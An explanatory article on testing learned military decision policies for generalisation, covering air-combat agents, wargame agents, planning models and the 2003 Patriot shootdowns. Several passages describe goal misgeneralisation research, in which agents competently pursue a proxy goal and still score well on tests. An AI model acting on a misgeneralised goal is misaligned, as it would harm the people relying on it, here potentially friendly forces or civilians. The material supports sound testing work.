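# Testing whether learned military decision policies generalise to new and ambiguous tactical situations

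## What a learned decision policy is and what it means for it to generalise

A learned decision policy is software that selects tactical actions, such as a turn, a route or a plan of attack, and whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. In the technical sense, a *policy* is a mapping from what a system observes to the action it takes. Armed forces and their suppliers have developed learned policies for air combat, for the simulated units in wargames and for staff planning, and a few now fly real aircraft. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July 2026 that an AI agent was controlling a converted F-16 fighter at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, after earlier dogfights by the experimental X-62A. In the same announcement, the programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the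 performance and trustworthiness of combat AI" in the confusion of real war.

Many of those questions concern generalisation, which is how well a policy performs in situations that its training did not include. A commander can infer something about how a human pilot will handle an unfamiliar enemy from that pilot's flying hours. It is much less clear whether a policy's simulated hours support the same inference, and testing this requires some exact terms.

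### One decision, step by step

The notation comes from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choosing actions in sequence. At time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which covers everything relevant: positions, fuel, ammunition, what the enemy is about to do. The system receives an observation $o_t$, usually only a part of that state. The policy, written $\pi$, converts the observation into an action $a_t$, or into a probability for each available action. The world then moves to a new state, and a number $r_t$, the reward, scores the result. Adding up the rewards over one engagement, or *episode*, gives the return:

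$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype of the same name that suggests courses of action (proposed plans for reaching a military objective) to the leaders of small units. In its training scenario, a squad of about ten soldiers attacks an enemy squad in a simulated village. The observation consists of the agent's coordinates and the expected coordinates of the objective. If the policy's action is a step forward, the outcome is a position slightly nearer the enemy, and the reward is 0.002. A step away gives a reward of −0.0008, and bumping into an obstacle gives −0.002.

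Fighting affects the score far more. Each enemy death adds 0.45 points, each friendly death subtracts 0.50, destroying the whole enemy squad adds 5, and losing the whole friendly squad subtracts 5. An attack that closes in over 200 steps, loses three soldiers and kills all ten defenders therefore returns 0.4 − 1.5 + 4.5 + 5 = 8.4, if we ignore discounting. A policy that learns from these rewards will learn to accept such losses, because the designer set a small penalty for them relative to the reward for destroying the enemy squad.

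The designer also chooses what the policy observes, which here is only two sets of coordinates. A machine gun in an upstairs window changes neither set, so the policy's output is the same whether or not the gun is there. Systems with richer observations have the same problem to a lesser degree. Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software*, noted that sensor limits and electronic warfare often hide part of the state in simulated air combat.

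### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind is the scripted agent, a program that makes decisions using rules people wrote. Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, report that scripted agents still predominate in the combat simulations that support wargaming. The one in their experiments compares the strength of the two sides, adopts an offensive or defensive posture, attacks any enemy unit within range, and otherwise moves towards the map hexagon with the best score. Anyone can read such rules and predict what the agent will do, but the rules cover only what their writers thought of. Scripted agents are still a serious standard of comparison. Black and Darken write that reinforcement learning had yet to surpass humans or hard-coded agents in the more complex combat simulations. Rules also have a place in planning software, where *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated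 Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes them as transparent and consistent with doctrine.

Imitation policies learn from recorded decisions, usually by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to match an expert's action in each recorded situation. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, did this with 30 simulator flights by a Brazilian Air Force pilot. Each was a pop-up attack, in which the aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives on a ground target. Their best network accounted for about 97 per cent of the variance in the pilot's control inputs. That figure measures how closely the network matched the pilot's commands, not how well it could fly the attack unaided. All the recordings also began at the same starting point. When a network flies by itself, its small errors carry it into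 positions that the pilot never visited and the recordings don't cover. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this problem, called covariate shift, among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies in deployment.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without an expert. The system acts in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the return. Most of the flight trials that made news in 2025 and 2026 concern air combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft detect each other by sensor and fight with long-range missiles. In June 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Saab Gripen E fighter against a crewed Gripen D with simulated weapons, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Osborne's *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen* confirms that Centaur was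 trained with reinforcement learning. By November 2026 Saab had also flown its own agents in such scenarios, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, but the report does not identify the "various AI techniques" they use. Close-range mock dogfights have become routine for AI systems, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

Real systems often combine these kinds of policy. Dantas and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning policy for two-against-two air combat, which chose a new heading and airspeed roughly every five seconds. It replaced a single node in a behaviour tree, a scripted hierarchy of checks and manoeuvres. Collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base remained scripted. Testing such an aircraft measures the whole system, so a tester has to find out which part was responsible for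 a good result.

Planners built on language models work more slowly. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. A planner built on one turns a commander's intent and a description of the situation into a plan. It still fits the definition of a policy, with a document as the observation and a course of action as the action. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a trial of one such planner, COA-GPT, in a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Thunderforge, a project for US commands in the Pacific and Europe, has a wider remit that includes drafting operations plans and automatically wargaming the alternatives (DefenseScoop, 2025). US Indo-Pacific Command first used online AI tools in its Pacific Sentry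 exercise in April 2025 and planned to add Thunderforge in the next phase, an official told Defense One (2025). The US Air Force has compared AI planners with human staff in its DASH experiments.

Each kind fails differently in unfamiliar situations. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement-learning policies are closely tied to the simulator they were trained in and may generalise weakly to new platforms or weapon parameters. They say language models have broad prior knowledge but can produce plans that break limits on ammunition or physical movement. They offer this contrast as the motive for their own planner, not as a measured comparison. Testers also face a practical difference, because the developers of an air-combat policy can list the scenarios in its simulator, whereas a language model has learned from so much text that it is hard to establish whether a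 given problem is new to it.

### The training distribution and the generalisation gap

The *training distribution* is the range of situations met in training and how often each occurs. Each scenario can be treated as a draw of a *context*, $c$, which is the set of conditions that stay fixed for the whole episode: the terrain, the forces on each side, the enemy's way of behaving and the quality of the sensors. Training draws contexts from one set, $C_{\text{train}}$, and testing draws them from another, $C_{\text{test}}$.

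Dantas and colleagues, for example, trained an air-combat policy on a narrow set of situations. The starting distance varied evenly between 20 and 60 nautical miles, but every fight involved only F-16s, began head-on, stayed at 25,000 feet, and set the policy against opponents that followed expert-written rules. Training on that set can run for thousands of episodes without including a climb or an enemy that changes tactics, and Dantas and colleagues warn that the policy may overfit to a predictable adversary.

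*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the generalisation gap as a difference between two averages. Writing $R(\pi, C)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ over contexts drawn from $C$,

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

In *BVR Sim*, for example, Sun and Tan (2026) tested a policy trained only on the F-16. They switched off its learning and had it fly the F-16 and four other aircraft in 960 one-against-one fights each. If a win counts as 1 and any other result as 0, the average return is the win rate. The policy won 52.81 per cent of its fights in the F-16 and an average of 45.50 per cent in the other four aircraft, so the gap is 7.31 percentage points.

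| Aircraft | Learned policy, wins (%) | Gap from the F-16 (points) | Scripted baseline, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 (in training) | 52.81 | – | 31.88 |
| F-15 | 47.40 | 5.41 | 3.82 |
| F/A-18 | 22.00 | 30.81 | 11.41 |
| F-22 | 80.11 | −27.30 | 44.31 |
| F-4N | 32.47 | 20.34 | 8.75 |

The average drop of seven points hides a large loss in the F/A-18, where the policy lost more than half its success, because the policy did so well in the F-22. The F-22 result is weak evidence of generalisation. The scripted baseline, which had no training to generalise from, also won more often in that aircraft, so the F-22 is probably just an easier context. In the F-15, by contrast, the baseline's success fell sharply while the learned policy's hardly fell.

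The results on new aircraft also depended on a conventional flight controller, which engineers had tuned for each aircraft. The policy issued only tactical commands (heading, altitude, speed, fire), and the controller carried them out. When Sun and Tan used the F-16 settings for every aircraft, the average over the four unseen aircraft fell to 13.21 per cent. Much of the generalisation therefore came from this tuning. Sun and Tan could recover only aggregate results from this older experiment, and they claim only that some useful tactical behaviour carried over.

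The survey cautions that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of about zero, because it is equally bad everywhere, and that a test set that happens to be easier or harder than the training set will distort the gap. It recommends reporting the gap only alongside the score on new contexts. A gap can also appear when the kind of situation has not changed. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training on a small number of contexts typically produces a policy overfitted to the details of those contexts, even when the test contexts come from the same distribution.

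### Between the known cases and beyond them

A test measures *interpolation* if its contexts lie within the range of the training contexts, and *extrapolation* if they lie outside it. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a test can interpolate along one dimension and extrapolate along another. With the Brazilian training set, a fight that starts at 43 nautical miles is interpolation and one that starts at 80 is extrapolation. A fight that starts at 43 miles against an enemy who adapts is interpolation in distance but extrapolation in enemy behaviour, so a good result at that distance against the usual opponents is no evidence of how the policy would perform against this one.

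The first Centaur flights varied the starting distance, speed and angle of approach, and TWZ reports that some runs also cut off the data from command and control. Whether any of these runs counted as extrapolation depends on what the simulator had covered beforehand, and observers could not have learned that from the flights alone.

Enemy behaviour, unlike distance or speed, cannot be placed on a scale, since no tactic lies halfway between an ambush and a frontal attack. For such conditions, the only workable test of familiarity is whether the condition appeared in training, and how often. Combinations add a further complication, because training may have included many cases of night fighting and many of jamming but none of both together.

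### New is not the same as unclear

A situation is *novel* when it includes something absent from training, such as a new weapon, terrain or enemy tactic. The evidence is *ambiguous* when it leaves several readings of the situation plausible and those readings call for different actions. Either can occur without the other, though people tend to confuse them because both make a commander uneasy.

Suppose the enemy deploys a surface-to-air missile with twice the range of any in training, and intelligence has established its range and position. The situation is new but unambiguous, and a human pilot would need only a short briefing to know to stay out of range. The policy may still fly into range, because training never penalised it for being at that distance from a missile.

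Suppose two enemy fighters, of a familiar type and at a familiar distance, turn away. The policy should pursue if they are retreating, but hold back if they are drawing it towards a hidden third aircraft. It has encountered both cases thousands of times, but can't tell them apart because the radar picture is the same in both.

*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a minimal example of this problem. There are two possible contexts and two possible actions, and the reward is 1 if the action and context differ and 0 if they match. A policy that cannot observe the context cannot work out which action is best, however long it trains. More information can help, either a direct report of the context or a memory of earlier observations from which the policy can infer it. For example, several more seconds of radar track might show whether the two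 fighters are really leaving.

Without that information, the policy learns whichever choice was right more often in training. Suppose 70 per cent of such turns in training were real retreats, and a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Always pursuing then earns 0.7 on average and always holding back earns 0.3, so the policy learns to pursue. If the enemy later makes the feint its standard tactic, and 70 per cent of turns are feints, the same policy earns 0.3 on average. The generalisation gap is 0.4, even though every radar picture still looks like one from training at the moment of decision.

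## Why fitting a rule set does not settle new or ambiguous cases

Training the policy on a procedure that experienced people have already agreed only appears to avoid these problems. The developers then count how often the policy's choice matches the procedure, but even a score of 100 per cent falls well short of proving that the policy can identify aircraft, as a small invented example shows.

### Two policies that fit the same records

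Suppose an air-defence unit handles every aircraft on its radar (every *contact*) by three rules:

1. If the contact answers the electronic identification signal, hold fire.
2. If it does not answer and is outside the safe corridor for friendly aircraft, engage.
3. Otherwise, wait and keep tracking.

The unit has an archive of 1,000 contacts, each with the action that the rules prescribe. Two developers each train a policy to reproduce those actions. One policy depends on whether a contact is inside the corridor, as the rules do. The other depends on speed, engaging fast silent contacts and waiting on slow ones. Both match the archive perfectly because every silent contact outside the corridor happened to be fast and every one inside it slow.

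| Contacts in archive | Answers signal | In corridor | Speed | Rules | Corridor policy | Speed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | yes | either | either | hold fire | hold fire | hold fire |
| 250 | no | no | fast | engage | engage | engage |
| 150 | no | yes | slow | wait | wait | wait |
| 0 | no | no | slow | engage | engage | wait |
| 0 | no | yes | fast | wait | wait | engage |

Suppose a medical helicopter with a dead transponder strays out of the corridor. The corridor policy shoots it down and the speed policy waits. Then a friendly jet, also with a dead transponder and short of fuel, flies home fast along the corridor. This time the corridor policy waits and the speed policy shoots. Nothing in the archive favours one policy over the other. Setting aside 200 of the archived contacts as a test would not help, because both policies would score 100 per cent on those too. Collecting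 another million contacts of the same kinds would not help either.

The number of policies that fit the archive grows quickly with the number of missing combinations. Three yes-or-no features make eight combinations, and the archive lacks two of them. With three possible actions for each missing combination, $3^2 = 9$ policies match the archive perfectly. Ten such features make 1,024 combinations, and if an archive covered 1,000 of them, $3^{24}$ policies, or about 282 billion, would still match it perfectly.

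*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the network's *inductive biases* (its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others) and on chance, including the random values training starts from. A developer who trains the same network twice can therefore get the same training score but a different policy.

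The unit could avoid this by programming the three rules directly, which would guarantee the corridor policy. But the helicopter would then certainly be lost, because whoever wrote rule 2 was thinking only of attacking aircraft. A policy can match the procedure without choosing the right action, and the archive contains only the procedure's answers.

### Keeping the skill and losing the aim

In a new setting, the speed policy might still track and shoot very well but behave as though it had a different aim from the intended one. Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the software has desires. The failure can occur even when the designer has specified the reward correctly.

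Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. They trained an agent in a video game where the only reward was for reaching a coin, always placed at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in a sample of 102. The rewarded object in training had always been both yellow and a line, and the agent had learned to associate the reward mostly with colour.

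A later experiment measured how many training cases need to distinguish the intended goal from a similar one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. In most mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner meant taking the same route. The researchers varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested each policy on 256 mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Under the standard method, which draws fresh mazes from a fixed mixture, the policies kept heading for the corner until about 10 per cent of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests needed about the same share of distinguishing cases, while a third task, with the cheese on or off a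 dish, needed only about 1 per cent.

The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes that separate the two aims. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. With $\alpha = 0.01$, fixing the fault can raise the average training return by at most 0.01, and training rarely gets that close to perfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy with the wrong aim can meet that standard.

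Their proposed remedy replaces the fixed mixture with a program that searches for mazes where the policy's *regret* is high, meaning it falls far short of the best achievable return. Mazes with the cheese away from the corner have high regret for a corner-seeking policy, so the program selects them more often. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when only 1 per cent of the mazes in the underlying mixture were distinguishing ones. In the keys-and-chests task, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best achievable return badly. The method also needs a source that can produce the distinguishing cases and a correct reward for them. For the archive above, somebody would first have to enable the simulator to generate slow, silent aircraft outside the corridor and decide what the policy should do about them.

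These are toy mazes, and the difference between 1 and 10 per cent across three similar tasks is a good reason not to apply either number to air combat. The mechanism carries over more easily. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points by collecting apples, lost them when monsters caught it, and could collect shields for protection. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, whereas agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. An air-combat policy trained only on short engagements could similarly keep evading a threat that no longer exists.

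Competence can make the result worse when an agent has learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected many penalties, although it could observe them. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. A tester who measured only how well the agent got round the obstacles would have rated it highly.

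### What an unclear contact costs

The three rules also convert evidence into an action without recording how strong the evidence was or how bad a mistake would be. This weakness would remain even if the archive contained every combination.

Take a contact that is either hostile or civilian, and let $p$ be the probability that it is hostile. Wrongly engaging a civilian costs 100, missing a hostile costs 25, and waiting for identification costs 2. A correct choice costs nothing. The expected losses are

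$$L_{\text{engage}} = 100(1-p), \qquad L_{\text{hold}} = 25p, \qquad L_{\text{wait}} = 2,$$

where holding means letting the contact pass as harmless.

| Chance of hostile | Engage | Hold | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 1.25 | 2 | hold |
| 60% | 40 | 15 | 2 | wait |
| 99% | 1 | 24.75 | 2 | engage |

A contact that is 60 per cent likely to be hostile can fairly be called "probably hostile", but engaging it is still by far the worst choice. With these penalties, waiting is best whenever the probability that the contact is hostile lies between 8 and 98 per cent. If there is no time to wait, engaging is better than holding only above 80 per cent.

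The figure of 2 holds only if waiting always settles the question. If waiting settles it with probability $q$, and the unit otherwise has to let the contact pass, the expected loss from waiting at 60 per cent is $2 + 15(1-q)$. This is below 15 as long as $q$ exceeds 2/15, or about 13 per cent. Even a modest chance of learning more is therefore worth the delay if the delay itself adds little loss, which would not be the case if the contact might be a missile a minute away.

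A label copied from rule 2 doesn't record how certain the identification was or how costly a mistake would be. The archive entry is "engage" both for a contact that is 60 per cent likely to be hostile and for one that is 99 per cent likely, so a policy that imitates the entries treats them alike. The policy's own probabilities don't recover the missing information, because a network trained on the rules' output estimates how likely the rules are to prescribe "engage". That estimate can be 100 per cent even when the aircraft's identity is uncertain. The labels also stay the same when the costs change. A unit that moves from a battlefield to a busy civilian air route needs a much higher threshold for firing, but the labels in its archive still reflect the old threshold.

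Reinforcement learning can restore the information about how bad each outcome is, because a designer can write 100, 25 and 2 into the reward as penalties. The probability that a contact is hostile then comes from how often such contacts were hostile in the simulator. If that frequency is wrong, the policy fails as it did against the feigned retreats.

The calculation has the same form as a model by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. The model compares a risky action, whose payoff depends on the true state of the world, with a safe action, whose payoff is the same in every state. In the paper, *prediction* means estimating the state, and *judgment* means working out the payoffs. In the calculation here, 60 per cent is a prediction, and 100, 25 and 2 are judgments.

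### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew. The Patriot crew had correctly followed fixed rules on unclear evidence. People had written the system's classification criteria by hand, so this was not a failure of machine learning.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, coming directly towards it. The computer had classified the track by its flight profile and its lack of reply to the identification signal. The classification criteria were "very broad" because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles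 in use around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent towards the airfield met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power loss that the cockpit did not indicate. The battery also lacked the codes for the simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they complied with their rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said the battery misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In hindsight, waiting was the right choice, but it would have seemed dangerous to people who believed a missile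 was about to hit them. The inquiry directed much of its criticism at the criteria, the training and the missing communications.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, reports that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

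The same system did well against the threat it was designed for. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, of which eight succeeded and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft also flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions.

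An accuracy score based on those figures could be very misleading. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so a test that counted sorties without a wrongful shootdown would have scored the system above 99.99 per cent. Yet US units carried out only 11 Patriot engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A policy that reproduced Patriot's criteria perfectly would have had the same error rate, and its developers could truthfully have reported complete agreement with the approved procedure.

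Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown the Patriot system misclassifying tracks, but that this information did not reach the operators' training. Units practised routines and learned to trust the system. After the war, the Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

### The claim that learning handles the new

People often argue for reinforcement learning by pointing to the limits of fixed rules. Kelly, Pevey and Roach list three advantages of reinforcement learning over rule-based models in *Reinforcement learning for autonomous and novel behavior in OneSAF*, an undated briefing on adding learned behaviour to a US Army combat simulation. Under "Adaptation" they write, "Decisions are made even if situation is new."

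This is true as a description of the software, because a neural network converts any set of input numbers into an action, even one unlike anything in its training. But any rule set that ends with "otherwise", such as the three-rule procedure, also produces a decision in every new situation, and so does a random-number generator. The learned policy has an advantage only if its decisions are better than those of the rules, which has to be measured.

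The briefing's own results are mixed. Its learned soldier started from random locations and had to kill a patrolling enemy and occupy a town. Kelly and colleagues give it four stars for movement and one for firing. In one run it did not fire "even when conditions are right", and they say rule-based firing was still better. They reasonably explain that the soldier got feedback on its movement at every step, but seldom met the enemy, and the effects of a shot came late. The policy still made a decision at every step, and it often wrongly decided not to shoot an enemy.

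Kelly and colleagues also report behaviour that nobody had scripted, which is a real achievement for a system with no rules about tactics. The soldier hid until the enemy stopped patrolling and then fired, or spotted the enemy and withdrew to shoot from long range. They attribute this behaviour partly to the soldier's poor shooting, so it is hard to tell whether the soldier had learned good tactics or a way to compensate for that weakness. They give no scores on scenarios kept out of training, so their results do not test the claim about new situations.

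Black and Darken also contrast rigid scripts with adaptable learning, and they measured how both performed. Over five sets of random scenarios, with 100,000 games on each, their scripted agent averaged a score of about −1 against a copy of itself. An agent that controlled every unit through reinforcement learning averaged −603 against the same opponent. A hybrid, in which a learned manager chose where to fight and scripts did the fighting, averaged 490. The fully learned agent was still improving when it reached its training limit, so −603 is not the best the method can do. However, all these games used the same scenario seeds as training. The hybrid's large lead is good evidence for combining the two approaches on familiar problems. The fully learned agent still played too poorly on those problems for its handling of unfamiliar ones to matter yet.

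### Judgement, abduction and broadly trained models

Some scholars think that better training can't close this gap, because war requires a kind of thinking that machine learning does not supply. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) apply economists' distinction between prediction and judgement to armed forces. They define judgement as "the specification of payoffs". They argue that as machine learning makes prediction easier, judgement becomes more valuable because the two are complements, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

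Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how clearly people can define the goal. They expect machines to take over much of logistics, which has good data and clear goals, and people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, which have neither. Clear goals and sparse data are dangerous together because the machine acts on bad predictions to pursue its goal. Their example is an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops, and Patriot's rule against anti-radiation missiles fits that description closely. They also expect an enemy who sees an AI system solve a problem well to try to change the problem, so data from past fights may lose their relevance just when they seem sufficient. Their later *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) keeps the conclusion that reliance on AI makes people more important in war.

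This argument still leaves room for automation. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that one human judgement can govern many automated decisions if commanders can state the payoffs in advance. Setting the costs at 100, 25 and 2 would be such a judgement. The difficulty is with cases that nobody foresaw when setting those numbers, such as a hijacked civilian airliner.

Hunter and Bowen (2023) make a stronger claim in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*. They argue that machine learning relies on *induction*, which extends patterns from past cases to new ones, while command in war needs *abduction*, which starts from a puzzling observation and looks for the best explanation for it. In their view, more data or computing power will not help because induction cannot replace abduction.

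The Tornado case illustrates the difference. Induction from missile profiles suggests that a fast, descending, silent track is probably a missile. An officer reasoning abductively might ask what else could produce that track, notice that it led towards a friendly airfield while aircraft were returning, and suspect a failed transponder. The British inquiry thought it likely that a fuller picture of the airspace would have helped the air defence crew reach that conclusion. They did not reach it, and Hawley's account of drills and trust in the system explains why. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions. For the same reason, this is not enough by itself, because handing a case to a person helps only if that person has the time, information and training to disagree with the machine.

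The main reply to Hunter and Bowen is that the systems have changed. They criticise "narrow" AI, and a note in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* treats general AI as science fiction. "Narrow" was a reasonable description of a policy trained in one simulator. It fits current language models poorly, because their training covers far more kinds of situation than any combat simulator and they now handle a great deal of unfamiliar material. Given the Tornado's track and the location of the airfield, such a model can readily suggest that the transponder has failed. To a battery commander who needs that suggestion, it matters little whether it came from abduction or very broad induction. In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith similarly focuses on what the systems can do, and he treats it as an open question whether judgement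 can remain exclusively human.

The reply rebuts the claim that no amount of data could help. It doesn't show that a particular planner will choose well in a particular new situation. Evidence for that has to come from trials such as the US Air Force's DASH-3. The reply also has little bearing on the small, fast policies that fly aircraft, most of which have trained only on simulated flight. Suggesting an explanation is also only part of the task, because someone still has to judge how likely it is and what would be lost by acting on it.

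Broad training does not remove the problem of two policies fitting the same examples either. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of unknown letters and then completed a sum. Each example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher adapted correctly to sums with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?", because the examples fitted "always ask something first" as well as they fitted "ask for what you need". Gopher is long out of date, and current models would not make that mistake. However, a staff officer could still create the same ambiguity for a modern planning model by giving it ten example plans that all happen to open with an artillery barrage.

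## Training in varied simulations and what carried over to flight

If ten example plans all open with an artillery barrage, the obvious remedy is to add plans that open in other ways. Developers of combat policies can add variety on a huge scale because a simulator can present a different situation in every episode. They randomise the simulator's settings, make the policy fight copies of itself, or have a program generate harder scenarios. Some train a new policy for each mission rather than one policy for many. All of these methods depend on what the simulator can represent. US flight tests since December 2022 have given some evidence of how much of the training carries over to a real aircraft.

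### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation means varying a simulator's settings during training so that real conditions fall within the range the policy has trained on. The developer gives a range to each uncertain setting, such as the aircraft's weight, the engine's response time or the noise in the sensors, and the simulator draws new values every episode or every few episodes. Usually the policy does not observe these values, so it can score well only by acting in a way that works across most of them. In the notation of the generalisation gap, training still maximises $R(\pi, C_{\text{train}})$, but with a wider $C_{\text{train}}$.

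*GzDRL* (2026), which presents software for training robot policies, includes a small example in which a simulated four-rotor drone had to balance an upright pendulum. One policy trained with a fixed mass, inertia and motor response. For the other, the simulator multiplied each of these by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised settings, the first policy averaged a reward of 440 and the second 643. The first had scored higher during training, 428 against 398, so a developer who chose by training score would have picked the worse policy. The test varied the same physical properties as the training, so it measured interpolation and doesn't show how either policy would fly under a different kind of change, such as a broken rotor.

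The method assumes that the real world falls "within the training support" (*Learning When to Stop*, 2026), meaning that training could have generated the conditions the policy later meets. This has often held in robotics. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) describes a vision system that learned only from synthetic images with random textures and lighting, then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The same review describes four-legged robots for which randomising the physics was not enough, so engineers first had to model the motors better and then randomise only what remained uncertain. Varying the parameters of a wrong model widely may still not reproduce the real system. For example, if a real motor responds with a delay that the simulator lacks, no value of friction or mass will reproduce that delay.

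Besides the policy trained only on the F-16, Sun and Tan trained another on all five aircraft in their air-combat simulator. With the right flight controller for each aircraft, the second policy won 55.29 per cent of its fights, compared with 46.96 per cent for the first. It did better even in the F-16, winning 65.85 per cent compared with 52.81 per cent. Because its training included all five aircraft, these scores don't show how it would perform in an unfamiliar one. Varied training also didn't remove the need for engineers to tune the controller for each aircraft. When every aircraft used the F-16's controller settings, the second policy won fewer than 1 per cent of its fights in the F-22 and the F/A-18.

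Randomisation can vary only the conditions that a simulator models. Sun and Tan acknowledge that their simulator only partly models electronic warfare, communications, weather and terrain masking. A developer could generate a million combinations of aircraft and starting position in it without producing a realistic case of jamming.

Simply widening every range is risky. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a theoretical limit on how much performance a policy can lose between simulation and reality when developers draw evenly from $N$ candidate simulators. The limit grows in proportion to $N^3 \log N$, so going from 10 candidates to 20 raises it about tenfold. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the guarantee weakens quickly. The paper's alternative is to fit the range to recordings from the real system. This is feasible for an aircraft's handling, but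 few such recordings exist for a future enemy's tactics.

Training with randomised simulators can also produce a policy that breaks a safety limit in flight, even when every simulator is nearly right. Suppose a policy may fly below a minimum altitude in at most 1 per cent of fights. A steep diving attack does so in 0.9 to 1.0 per cent of fights in the simulators, but in 1.1 per cent in the real aircraft. The attack wins more often than the gentler alternative, so training selects it, and the real aircraft breaks the 1 per cent limit. *SPiDR* (2025) proves that this can happen however close the simulators are to reality, and whatever weights the developer gives them. A policy that maximises reward tends to use its whole safety allowance, leaving no margin for simulator error.

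### Self-play

Varying mass and friction does not produce a clever enemy. Self-play does so by having a policy fight earlier versions of itself. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory used it to train agents for simulated dogfights:

1. The system keeps a store of past agents. The newest agent fights opponents from that store, and the system picks strong opponents more often than weak ones.
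2. At intervals, the system calculates the new agent's win ratio.
3. Once the ratio is high enough, the system adds a frozen copy of the agent to the store, and training continues with the next version.

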